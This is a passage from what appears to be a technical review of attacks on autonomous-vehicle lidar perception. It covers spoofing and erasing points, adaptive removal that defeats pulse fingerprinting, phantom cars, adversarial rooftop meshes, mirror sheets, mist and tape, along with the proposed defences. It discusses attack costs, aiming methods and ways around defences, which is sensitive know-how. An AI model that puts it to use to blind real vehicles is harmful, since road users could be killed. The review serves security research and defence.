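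Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomness as possible, but their results don't show that more is always better. For PointPillars trained on KITTI, the attack success rate was 2% with the Helios's small timing errors and 60% with the largest errors in the study.

Fingerprinting, by contrast, worked better against removal than against injection. When the researchers modelled it by keeping a random 100 points of the phantom car, the success of injection fell by only 3% on average. The 113 points in the measurement were spread over a wide sector, so a phantom car in a real attack would probably receive fewer, but detection dropped substantially only when about ten were left. Fingerprinting lowered the success of removal by 63% on average, because most of a real car's points survive if an attacker can change only about 100.

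In a driving simulator, Apollo approached a stationary car at 40 km/h while the researchers simulated high-frequency removal. When the attack started 17 m or more from the car, the vehicle with the Helios crashed in all ten trials at each distance. The vehicle with the XT32 never crashed. Random timing had reduced the share of cars hidden from the detectors, but it didn't prevent the crashes.

A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, and eye-safety rules limit their total power. With N pulses, each gets 1/N of the power. The researchers estimate that this reduces the lidar's range to 1/√N of what a single pulse would reach, so using four pulses would halve it.

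In the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues then found a way around fingerprinting. Denser pulses are more likely to match the fingerprint by chance, but sending them continuously overheats the laser. Their adaptive high-frequency removal therefore sends them only while the lidar scans the target. In a 20-degree sector, it erased 96% of the XT32's points and all of the points from the Hesai AT128, which also uses fingerprinting. The non-adaptive version erased at most about 20%. In a 60-degree sector, the adaptive attack erased only 38% of the XT32's points and 90% of the AT128's, because the laser had less time to cool.

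The chance of a match also depends on how much error in the fingerprint the sensor tolerates. A third lidar, the Livox Mid-360, probably tolerates too much, since ordinary high-frequency removal erased all its points in a 20-degree sector. Makers could improve protection by tightening this tolerance.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) also concludes that a car can still fail to detect pedestrians despite random timing and fingerprinting. The chip design in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* combines two kinds of fingerprint and changes their random settings with every shot, so that knowing the design isn't enough to imitate an echo.

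### Attacks on a moving car

Before 2025, researchers had tested point removal only on lidars moving at 5 km/h or less. In the 2025 study, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar at 10 to 60 km/h towards the attack equipment, which was beside a private road. The attack began about 110 m away and aimed to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. The researchers made four runs at each speed, and the attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

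The table shows how often the attack succeeded at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. The Horizon has random timing and the AT128 has fingerprinting.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, high-frequency removal | Horizon, no attack | AT128, adaptive removal | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
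| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The result for the Horizon is strong because a pedestrian who stays hidden until the car is 20 m away appears too late for the car to stop. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 m to brake, plus 8 m if it takes half a second to react.

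The evidence for the AT128 is weaker. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate doesn't show any effect. The attack was reliable only beyond 40 m, so the car could still have room to stop if the detector found the pedestrian soon after the car came within that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rates at close range to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light.

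They also projected a ghost wall in front of the moving car, against a VLP-32c lidar, whose firing pattern is predictable. A wall is easier to fake than a car because paired points at the same distance still form a flat surface. At 60 km/h, the attack added an average of 1,016 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from the wall, but only 248 at 50 to 60 m.

Zhang and colleagues cite this study as showing that a wall of 1,000 points triggers emergency braking, but that claim merges two experiments. In the 60 km/h test, a person was driving, and the researchers inferred that an automated car would have to brake hard. In a separate test, a small automated vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Its software detected obstacles by grouping nearby points, so the test doesn't show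 how a voxel or graph network would respond to the wall.

The same vehicle also drove towards an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. It normally stopped 7 m away, but under high-frequency removal it drove into the inflatable. This is direct evidence that erasing points can cause a collision, at least at walking pace.

### Aiming, synchronization and weather

An aiming error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 m at 100 m. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that both vehicles in the PLA-LiDAR road trials moved at about 5 km/h, 5 to 15 m apart. The attackers aimed by hand.

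Sato and colleagues automated the aiming by tracking the infrared light that the lidar emits. Ordinary camera images had not been enough to locate the sensor at 10 m. A wide beam helped compensate for aiming errors. At 60 km/h, the attack erased 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 m with the widest beam, but 61% with the narrowest. The detector usually failed only when at least 95% of the points were gone, so a modest loss of aiming accuracy can defeat the attack.

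The system aims only from side to side, so it needs a flat, straight road and a lidar whose height the attacker knows. The parts cost about $2,300. Laboratory instruments and a laptop add about $11,000, although the researchers say cheaper instruments would work.

The need to synchronize with the lidar limits attacks that add phantom objects more than attacks that remove real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that adds points to mislead a car about its own position. It assumes a known scan pattern and may work poorly on lidars with random timing or fingerprints. An attacker therefore still depends on the target having an older lidar to add a convincing fake car, but not to erase a real one. None of these studies tested the lidars that Waymo builds for its robotaxis, which may have other protections.

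Sunlight seems to have little effect on how many points an attacker can add. The removal study by Cao and colleagues added fewer points outdoors than indoors, but Sato and colleagues added slightly more outdoors and suspect the beam in the earlier study was poorly focused.

Rain weakens both the real echo and the attack. In the model that Capraru and colleagues use, the share of light left after a path of s metres is

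exp(−0.01 · R^0.6 · s)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. In heavy rain of 30 mm per hour, an object 20 m away returns light over a 40 m path, which leaves 5% of it. An attacker's pulse from the same distance travels only 20 m and keeps 21%. Rain therefore gives the attacker an advantage over the real echo, though both get weaker.

Capraru and colleagues conclude that rain greatly shortens the distance from which an attacker can pick up the lidar's pulses, to as little as 6 m in some cases. They may overstate this effect, because their formula for the attacker keeps the round-trip exponent even though the light travels only one way to reach the attacker. They also report that rain removes so many real points that 10 to 20 well-placed false ones can produce a phantom car. Sato and colleagues report no road tests in rain, so it is unclear whether attacks from 100 m would still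 work in those conditions.

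## How current detectors respond to phantom and hidden vehicles

An early spoofing attack fooled a detector with only 60 points, a small fraction of what a real car just ahead of the lidar returns. Sun, Cao and colleagues investigated why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A real car can also produce few points when it is far away or mostly hidden behind something. The researchers suspected that detectors accept such a sparse pattern as a car anywhere, even right in front of the sensor with nothing in between.

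### A few points can pass for a near car

One experiment moved the lidar points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI scenes to 5 to 8 m ahead, then ran three detectors on the result: PointPillars, PointRCNN and the bird's-eye-view detector from Apollo 5.0. It did the same with 100 cars from more than 30 m away. The detectors found every moved car. In 99.5% of cases, the confidence changed by less than 10% for the hidden cars and less than 7.5% for the distant ones. One pattern of only 38 points fooled all three detectors.

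An attacker can create a phantom vehicle without access to the detector by copying the points of a partly hidden car from a public dataset or simulating a scan of a partly covered 3D model. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI point clouds, patterns with more than 60 points produced a phantom in over 80% of attempts on each of the three detectors. These patterns transferred between detectors much better than patterns optimized against one of them. The researchers optimized 20 patterns against Apollo's detector, and all 20 failed on the other two.

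Sun, Cao and colleagues used spoofing equipment to produce patterns of 140 and 47 points on a real lidar, then inserted the recordings into KITTI scenes. They fooled PointPillars in 98% of attempts, Apollo's detector in 88% and PointRCNN in 75%. These tests were digital, apart from a small check in the laboratory.

### Why detectors ignore occlusion

In training, the label for a partly hidden car is the box around the whole car, so a detector learns to infer a car from one visible corner. It could also learn that something should be hiding the rest, but its architecture makes this difficult because convolutions mostly combine nearby cells, and the object hiding the car may be many metres closer to the sensor. Designers also want a detector to recognize a car wherever it stands. PointRCNN, for example, measures points from the centre of each proposed box, so their coordinates no longer include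 the car's distance from the sensor.

A list of points also leaves out part of what the lidar measured. In *What You See is What You Get*, Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) point out that each pulse also shows the space between the sensor and the point to be empty. With a sparse phantom, many pulses pass through the place where the car's body should be. The researchers gave PointPillars a map of free, occupied and unknown space. On nuScenes, AP rose from 27.2% to 32.1% for cars that were less than 40% visible, but only from 84.3% to 86.3% for cars that were at least 80% visible. The map therefore contains useful information about occlusion, but Hu and colleagues didn't test whether it helps against phantoms.

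Giving detectors information about occlusion may not be enough to stop phantoms. Sun, Cao and colleagues rebuilt two designs that also process the scene as seen from the sensor, where a hidden car appears right beside the object that hides it. Phantoms fooled both about as often as they fooled plain PointPillars. Setting the features from the extra view to zero lowered AP only slightly, so the networks had learned to rely on the 3D features.

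Training on examples of the attack helped only a little. Inserting two fake patterns into every training scene lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN. AP for hard cars, which include heavily hidden ones, also fell by over 10%. The detectors seem to have become less likely to report any car with few lidar points, real or fake.

### How ATLAS simulates the attacks

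PointPillars and PointRCNN date from 2018, so these results may not apply to newer designs. In *ATLAS* (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues made twelve attacked versions of the Waymo validation recordings, totaling over 460,000 point clouds, and ran nine detectors on them.

Each phantom is a copy of the points from a real Waymo vehicle, with 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. In one setting, the phantom stays 15 to 20 m ahead of the moving car, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other, it stands still on the road, 15 to 20 m from the car when the attack ends. Each attack lasts 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, and alternates with clean periods of the same length. If the car drives at 50 km/h, a stationary phantom starts about 60 m ahead.

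The software uses ray-casting to determine which points hide others, sorting real and false points into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams. A dense phantom therefore casts a shadow, as a real car does.

These phantoms are more realistic than the sparse patterns from 2020. The number of points on a car falls with the square of its distance, so a car with 2,000 points at 6.5 m would have about 280 at 17.5 m. Waymo's lidar differs from KITTI's, but by this rough estimate the medium and large phantoms have at least as many points as a real car at 17.5 m.

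To hide a vehicle, the simulated attacker follows it and erases points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide. The attacker erases 97% of the points in a 10-degree sector, 100% at 20 degrees and 90% at 50 or 60 degrees, based on road tests by Sato and colleagues. The 20- and 60-degree rates match their results for the Hesai AT128. The Hesai XT32 lost far fewer points in a 60-degree sector, so ATLAS assumes one of the more vulnerable sensors.

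Zhang and colleagues left testing the attacks on hardware for later work. The phantoms may be too clean, since they lack the position errors of real equipment. The injection results apply mainly to cars whose lidar has no protection against spoofing.

### How often the attacks succeeded

The table shows attack success rates for phantoms with 500 to 1,000 points and for two of the removal sectors. Success again depends on whether a detected box reaches an IoU of 0.7. The detectors listed above CenterPoint-4f use one lidar frame, and LoGoNet also uses camera images.

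| Detector | Lidar frames | Clean mAP | Phantom moving with the car | Stationary phantom | 20° removal | 60° removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 | 68.6 | 12% | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 23% | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 20% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 28% | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 29% | 45% | 94% | 59% |
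| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

When the attack targets a 20-degree sector, nearly every attempt succeeds because no points remain there for a single-frame detector to use. With a 60-degree sector, a tenth of the points survive, so the detector can still find some vehicles.

The success rates for phantoms are well below the 80% in the 2020 study, but that study counted any vehicle detected at the target location. A box that is a metre out of place fails the 0.7 threshold but would still make the car brake. The copied points often show only one or two sides of the vehicle, which makes its length hard to estimate. The share of phantoms that would affect driving is therefore probably higher than the success rates in the table.

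The way the simulation positioned the copied points may also have lowered the rates. According to the text, the researchers centred the points on the vehicle's box, but their algorithm subtracts the points' mean position instead. If this shifted the points relative to the box, even a well-detected phantom could miss the threshold.

The phantoms barely change mAP, as the example of MSF-8f showed earlier. Seven of the nine detectors lost less than one point in their worst injection setting, and PTT scored 75.0 with the smallest phantoms, slightly more than on clean data. On KITTI, however, the attack by Sun, Cao and colleagues lowered PointPillars' AP for cars of moderate difficulty from 76.9% to 56.7%. They put a phantom in every scene, and KITTI labels only the objects in front of the recording car. Their score also covers only cars, whereas the mAP for ATLAS includes classes that the phantoms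 don't imitate.

### The trade-off between phantoms and hidden vehicles

Detectors that better withstand removal attacks tend to be easier to fool with phantoms. Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors by their robustness to each kind of attack and found a strong negative correlation between the ranks, with an R² of 0.87. They conclude that more accurate detectors recover better from missing points but are more vulnerable to false ones.

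The number of frames a detector uses seems to affect its response to these attacks more than its accuracy does. Stationary phantoms fooled MSF-8f in 54% of attempts but DSVT in only 37%, although DSVT is almost as accurate on clean data. They fooled CenterPoint-4f, which is less accurate than DSVT, in 45%. The closest comparison is between CenterPoint and CenterPoint-4f, which simply combines the points of four frames. The extra frames raised the success rate of stationary phantoms from 32% to 45% and lowered that of 60-degree removal from 77% to 59%. This is probably because points from earlier frames can fill gaps in a real car but also add to a phantom that has been there for several frames.

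The nine detectors in the correlation are also not fully independent. MSF-4f, MSF-8f and PTT all start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, so four of the nine share a first stage.

Part of the trade-off may come from the IoU threshold. A detector that places its boxes more precisely will have more boxes above 0.7 IoU on both real vehicles and phantoms. This lowers its measured vulnerability to removal and raises its measured vulnerability to injection, even if it reports no additional phantoms. Repeating the evaluation at an IoU of 0.3 or 0.5 would show how large this effect is.

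Sun, Cao and colleagues found an earlier sign of the same pattern when they attacked versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN saved during training. The versions with higher AP were easier to fool. The threshold can't explain this, because any detection at the target location counted as a success. But a half-trained detector probably gives most objects low confidence, so it would report fewer cars, both real and phantom.

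### Confident phantoms and weakened real cars

In most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, at least 20% of detected phantoms had a confidence above 0.7. That is far above the usual cutoff, so a driving system would have to raise its cutoff above 0.7 to ignore them. Phantoms with more points generally got higher scores. PHiM was an exception and mostly scored phantoms below 0.4 when they moved with the car.

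When a real vehicle remained detectable after a removal attack, its confidence score usually fell sharply. For MSF-8f, the most common score dropped by 0.62 to 0.76, depending on the sector width. A cutoff high enough to reject many phantoms would therefore also reject most of the real vehicles still detected after a removal attack.

### The weight of the current frame

The output of multi-frame detectors closely follows the newest frame, although they could in principle compare a sudden change with earlier frames. In a test with a 40-degree removal sector, the attack hid 47% of targets from CenterPoint-4f in the first attacked frame, when the other three frames were still clean. By the fourth attacked frame, it hid about 90%. In the first clean frame after the attack, the rate fell to about 15%, although three of the four frames were still attacked. The rate for PTT fell just as abruptly,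 from about 85% to 10%, with 31 attacked frames in its history.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that these detectors rely too much on the current frame. A simpler explanation for removal is that CenterPoint can find most cars from one clean frame, and missing points in older frames don't conflict with the new ones. PTT's long history also helps less than its length suggests, because PTT keeps earlier boxes instead of points, and its current proposals come from only the last four frames.

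Success with phantoms also peaked at the end of the attack and then fell quickly, so an attacker who wants a lasting error has to keep the attack going.

### Does ground-truth sampling cause the weakness?

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why better detectors accept more phantoms. Detectors with memory may carry errors from one frame to the next, or training may have prepared them to accept false objects. Ground-truth sampling resembles an injection attack because it pastes cars into training scenes without their shadows, except that the pasted cars are labeled as real.

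To separate these explanations, they added a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM, which processes each lidar sweep one sector at a time. LOT works before the boxes are predicted:

1. It estimates which cells of the current sector are occupied.
2. It predicts the same thing from the sectors before it.
3. It averages the two maps and discards voxels with low scores.

The researchers trained PHiM with and without LOT on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested both versions on a fifth of ATLAS. LOT lowered the success rate of removal attacks in every setting, by up to 4.5 percentage points, but the 20-degree attack still worked almost every time. The success rate of injection attacks rose in five of the six settings, by 2.4 points on average. The researchers argue that errors building up over time can't explain this increase, since LOT's predictions come from the same sweep,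 and that the increase supports the ground-truth sampling explanation.

This inference is weak because the experiment didn't vary ground-truth sampling, and neither the main text nor the appendix includes a detector trained without it. LOT also raised clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so it may have made PHiM better at finding anything that looks like a vehicle. The phantoms in ATLAS are copies of real vehicles, with realistic shadows and plenty of points, so a better vehicle detector should find more of them however it was trained. Sun, Cao and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points that match a real car, no detector could tell the fake from a real car using the point cloud alone.

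Ground-truth sampling could explain why detectors in the 2020 results accept partial cars with nothing hiding the rest. If a lorry hides most of a car in one scene, the method can paste the visible part into a scene without the lorry, which teaches the network to accept such cars. It doesn't readily explain why detectors also accept the points of a distant car at 5 m. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) warns that putting sparse objects close to the sensor could teach a network that the density of points doesn't depend on distance, but standard ground-truth sampling normally keeps each object at its original distance.

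The most direct evidence comes from *Real-Aug* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained CenterPoint on clean nuScenes data with and without ground-truth sampling. This technique pastes labelled objects into training scenes. With it, the detector found more bicycles but also reported more that didn't exist. Pasting increased the share of the feature map that bicycles occupy by a factor of 19, but the share for cars by only 1%. The usual nuScenes settings add two cars per frame, compared with the 15 that Lang and colleagues used on KITTI. Yet in simulations by Sato and colleagues, PointPillars trained on nuScenes detected the phantom car in every attempt. If that version used the usual settings, pasted cars are unlikely to be the main reason.

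Zhan and colleagues also took a detector trained only on real scenes and tested it on scenes with pasted objects, where it kept 74% of its normal mAP. This suggests that such a detector handles pasted objects less well, as the hypothesis would predict. But it kept 93% when they gave each object a more plausible position, heading, height and class. The steps they describe don't remove the points that a pasted object would hide, so missing shadows probably caused little of the original loss.

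A direct test would train the same detector in three ways: without pasted objects, with ordinary ground-truth sampling, and with sampling that corrects for what each pasted object hides. It would then compare how often phantoms fool each version, using confidence cutoffs at which all three find the same share of real cars. If only ordinary sampling made the detector easier to fool, the unrealistic scenes would be the cause. If both kinds of sampling did so equally, the cause would more likely be the extra cars in training. If all three versions were equally easy to fool, the cause would have to be something else, such as the need to recognize real cars from a few points.

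Training without pasted objects would lower accuracy on KITTI, where pasting them into training scenes raised AP for cars at moderate difficulty from 77.8% to 81.4% with SECOND and from 75.4% to 77.9% with PointPillars. Correcting the pasting need not lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested a version that removes any scene points in front of a pasted object. On nuScenes, AP for buses was 39.3% without pasting, 51.1% with ordinary pasting and 53.0% with the correction. They mainly pasted rarer classes and didn't test any attacks, but a detector trained with their method would be the third in the comparison.

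## Objects in the scene or on the sensor that mislead lidar

An attacker can also change a point cloud without emitting any light, by putting something in the path of the lidar's pulses. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, describe the effect of a solid object as

P′ = G(P, M, t)

where P is the original point cloud, M is the object's surface, t is its position and orientation, and G is a simulated lidar that produces the new point cloud P′. The attacker can fix t and search for a harmful shape M, or take an ordinary object and search for a harmful place t.

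### Optimizing a shape through a simulated lidar

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, searched for a single shape that would hide any car carrying it on its roof. They represented the shape as a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and optimized it as follows:

1. They started with a rounded mesh of 320 triangles, up to 1.4 m wide and 1 m tall.
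2. They fitted a car model to the target's lidar points to find its roof, and placed the mesh there.
3. They cast rays at the angles of KITTI's lidar, calculated where each ray hit a triangle, and added those points to the scan.
4. They ran the detector and calculated a loss.
5. They moved the corners of the triangles to lower the loss, and repeated this over thousands of cars.

The first part of the loss is the one given earlier for hiding an object, which lowers the confidence of every box near the true one. The second part is

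λ Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄ᵢ‖²

where vᵢ is a corner of the mesh and v̄ᵢ is the average position of its neighbours. This penalizes spikes.

A simulated lidar point moves smoothly when the corners of its mesh triangle move, so the gradient can pass from the detector's score back to the mesh. PIXOR blocks the gradient because it records only whether each voxel is occupied. For such detectors, Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. On a version of PIXOR that allows gradients, the genetic algorithm and the gradient-based attack worked about equally well.

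### Which detectors the rooftop object fooled

The often-cited 80% success rate applies to one version of PIXOR. The table shows results for meshes optimized separately for each detector.

| Detector | Input | Cars hidden |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR (density) | Voxels with point density | 80.9% |
| PIXOR | Occupied or empty voxels | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 32.3% |

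A car counted as hidden if the detector had found it before the attack but no longer produced a box with an IoU above 0.7 in the bird's-eye view. Some of these cars may therefore still have had a misplaced box.

The first three detectors flatten the scene into a bird's-eye view, where the object's points fall in the same area as the car's. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point it assigns to a car, so the attack has to suppress many more boxes when the car is near. The attack almost never succeeded against PointRCNN near the sensor, but it succeeded more often as distance increased. The researchers also gave PIXOR a pillar encoder without changing its later layers, and it became much more robust. This is better evidence that the input representation matters than a comparison of whole detectors.

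Ordinary cargo can cause the same error. An unmodified couch on the roof hid 23% of cars from PIXOR, and a canoe hid 27%. After optimization moved each corner by at most 3 cm, these rates rose to 69% and 60%. But the optimization could also rotate the object freely and slide it up to 10 cm, so part of the increase may come from placement.

Retraining PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs lowered the attack's success from 77.3% to 14.4%, even though Tu and colleagues optimized a new mesh against the retrained detector. AP on normal scenes rose from 74.4% to 74.9%.

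All of these tests were simulations on KITTI data. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an earlier attack that was tested physically, using an object designed to hide itself rather than a car. The researchers 3D-printed the object and scanned it with a lidar on a moving car. Apollo's detector missed it in all 36 frames, but also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames. The object seems to have worked, although frames from one short drive are not independent trials.

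### Choosing a place instead of a shape

Zhu and colleagues (2021) searched for locations where any object with a reflective surface, such as a commercial drone, would mislead a lidar system, according to *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *MirrorDrift* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same study, highly reflective objects changed the measured range and brightness and made detectors miss real objects.

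This attacker searches over only a few numbers, instead of the positions of 162 mesh corners, and doesn't have to manufacture anything. The detector is vulnerable because it uses nearby points as evidence about a car even when they belong to something else. However, a location that works for one scene and one approach may not work for another, whereas a rooftop object travels with the car it hides.

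A mirror also breaks the assumption that a pulse travels in a straight line. If a pulse travels 10 m to a mirror and another 8 m to a parked car, the lidar records a point 18 m away in the original direction, behind the mirror. A mirror in front of a real object can hide it by reflecting the pulses elsewhere. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) demonstrates both uses.

Mirror phantoms are recognizably dim. In recordings of real mirrors, *MirrorGuard* (2026) found that the phantoms' points were only 14% to 17% as bright as the background at the same distance, and that even a white car produced a dark phantom.

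### The 2025 re-examination

Cheng and colleagues argue that research on adversarial objects is hard to reproduce because few studies share their code and each uses a different set-up. They define the task as finding a mesh that could be physically built and that minimizes the detector's loss over many scenes. Whether a mesh can be built has no simple formula, so they approximate this condition with size limits and a smoothness penalty, as Tu and colleagues did. They acknowledge that the approximation doesn't adequately capture what is physically possible.

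They optimize objects in one set of scenes, test them in another, and measure the share of AP that a detector loses in the bird's-eye view and in 3D. They also compare each optimized object with the plain sphere it started as. The table shows the results for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI, as the share of AP lost in bird's-eye view / 3D. The last column is for one of the new loss functions they propose.

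| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% / 26.3% | 12.2% / 36.3% | 23.3% / 44.0% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% / 15.3% | 15.5% / 22.4% | 23.9% / 35.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% / 21.5% | 2.3% / 7.0% | 14.0% / 32.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% / 11.2% | 13.1% / 21.5% | 15.0% / 29.8% |
| SECOND | 1.3% / 9.6% | 3.3% / 12.7% | 7.8% / 17.5% |

The losses are much larger in 3D than in the bird's-eye view, probably because the object makes the predicted box too tall. For a car 1.5 m tall, an extra 0.65 m of height misses the 0.7 threshold, even if the box is otherwise perfect. A planner would still have that car's correct location, so the bird's-eye-view figures are a better guide to the danger.

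By that measure, the method of Tu and colleagues lowered the AP of PointPillars by only 12.2%, although in their own study it hid 57.5% of cars from the detector. The metric may explain part of the gap, because AP depends on the order of the confidence scores. An object that lowers every car's score by a similar amount can push many cars below a cutoff while AP hardly changes. The studies also used different versions of PointPillars and different selections of cars.

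When Cheng and colleagues tested the KITTI objects on scans from the CARLA driving simulator, the optimized shape often made no difference. SECOND and PV-RCNN lost accuracy because a large object was on the roof. The plain sphere reduced SECOND's 3D AP by 47.0% and PV-RCNN's by 41.2%, compared with 46.1% and 38.7% for the optimized objects.

The plain sphere is also a baseline for judging transfer between detectors. Objects made with Voxel R-CNN lowered PointPillars' 3D AP by about 24%, slightly less than the sphere did, so the optimization did not help against PointPillars. Objects made with PointRCNN transferred far better. The best of them lowered 3D AP by 57.3% on PointPillars and 26.7% on SECOND, more than objects made with those detectors did. Digital attacks on SECOND had shown the same pattern.

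The researchers also simulated four driving situations with PointPillars. In the one where a car cut into the lane, mAP was 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with an optimized object. After they added random noise to imitate a real sensor, the scores were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.19, in the same order. Noise should not make an unattacked detector more accurate, so it is unclear how well the noise imitates a real lidar.

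The physical test used a real lidar to scan a 3D-printed object on a small car. The paper reports that the attack worked but gives no success rate, so the gap between simulated and real scans remains unmeasured. The simulations also set the reflectance of every point to zero, while a real object's material affects how strong its echoes are and whether they return at all.

### Shadows with no object to cast them

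Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, laid a flat mirror sheet on the road to imitate the empty shadow behind a real car. The sheet reflects the pulses away from the sensor, and the detector detects a car in the resulting gap. In contrast, the sparse laser phantoms described earlier had the points of a car but no proper shadow.

The researchers traced this error to the labels in KITTI. Annotators could also see the camera images, so they drew boxes around cars that the lidar had barely recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no lidar points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to treat a gap of the right shape as a car.

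In simulation, the attack fooled PointPillars in every frame when the sheet was 11 to 21 m away. For the physical test, the researchers placed a sheet on a road and used a stationary lidar to record 50 scans from each of five distances.

| Distance to sheet | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

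For PointPillars, the phantom therefore lasted over at least 5 m but less than 15 m. A car at 50 km/h would cover this distance in 0.4 to 1.1 seconds, long enough for several lidar frames. SECOND-IoU, a variant of SECOND, was vulnerable from 8 to 23 m in simulation but was reliably fooled at only one distance on the road. The researchers attribute this to sensor noise.

The attack never fooled PointRCNN, because it builds boxes from points and the gap contains none. VoxelNeXt, which predicts boxes only from occupied voxels, might resist the attack for a similar reason, but the study didn't test it.

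The attack also failed on PointPillars models trained on nuScenes or Lyft data, whose labels include only objects with lidar points. When the researchers relabelled KITTI by a similar rule and retrained PointPillars, the attack became much less effective. This evidence is stronger than the evidence that ground-truth sampling causes phantoms, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and tested the result. However, they point out that labels for fully hidden cars help a system track vehicles that briefly disappear.

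Their defence, BBValidator, counts the lidar points in each predicted box and discards boxes with too few. It ignores points in the bottom few centimetres of the box, which may belong to the road. With a 5 cm margin and a minimum of eight points, it removed the phantom from all 111 attacked frames in the test. AP on normal KITTI scenes stayed at 77.3%.

That score probably understates the harm to detecting real vehicles, because it appears to be for moderate difficulty, which excludes the most heavily hidden cars. Kobayashi and colleagues found that higher minimums sometimes made the lidar detector miss real vehicles. An attacker might also get past the check by putting a small object on the sheet or injecting a few points with a laser. The 111 test frames contained only the original attack.

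Weather and traffic limit the attack too. Water droplets spoil the reflection, wind can move the sheet, and passing cars can bend it.

### Mist and smoke

Detectors normally treat a lidar point as part of a solid surface, but droplets and smoke particles also return echoes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues recorded both around a parked car in an open factory building, with a 32-beam lidar 10 m from the car. They sprayed water at four pressures, 2 to 8 m from the car.

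They then trained a generator on these recordings and inserted its artificial mist and smoke into KITTI and nuScenes scenes. Where several points lay in the same direction from the sensor, they kept only the nearest, so the mist or smoke both added points and hid parts of the car. They also searched for the placement and density that harmed detection most.

Across twelve detector models, the attack succeeded in 83% to 95% of cases with mist and 76% to 93% with smoke. With mist on KITTI, PointPillars failed in 93% of cases and PV-RCNN in 86%. This difference is much smaller than the one rooftop objects produced between detectors, which makes sense because no representation can recover points that the lidar never recorded.

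These rates are for generated clouds at the worst position the search found, not for the recorded mist and smoke. An attacker with a hose or a smoke machine has much less control over the cloud. Keeping only the nearest point may also exaggerate the effect, because a lidar that selects the strongest echo could still record a car through thin mist.

### Tape on the sensor

Calipari, Kühr and colleagues presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at a USENIX vehicle security symposium in August 2026. TUM's *M.Sc. Marco Calipari* lists it as a best paper award winner. The attacker sticks a particular type of tape over a car's lidar or camera (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). The attacker must touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside.

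The attack's name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. A lidar assumes that each echo comes from the direction in which it fired, so a bent beam would give the right distance in the wrong direction. At 30 m, a bend of 0.7 degrees would shift a car's apparent position sideways by 0.37 m, enough for the predicted box to miss the strict IoU threshold, and at 60 m the shift would double. If the whole view shifted together, the car's shape would stay intact, and a detector could report it with high confidence in the wrong place. Laskov gives no measurements of the shift or of the attack's success on a moving car.

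## What sensor fusion, tracking and planning do with a detection error

Most of the experiments so far end with a wrong or missing box from one detector. In a car, other software combines the detector's evidence with that of other sensors, tracks each object over several frames, and then decides whether to brake or steer. An attack affects the driving only if its error persists through all these steps.

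### Where a car combines camera and lidar evidence

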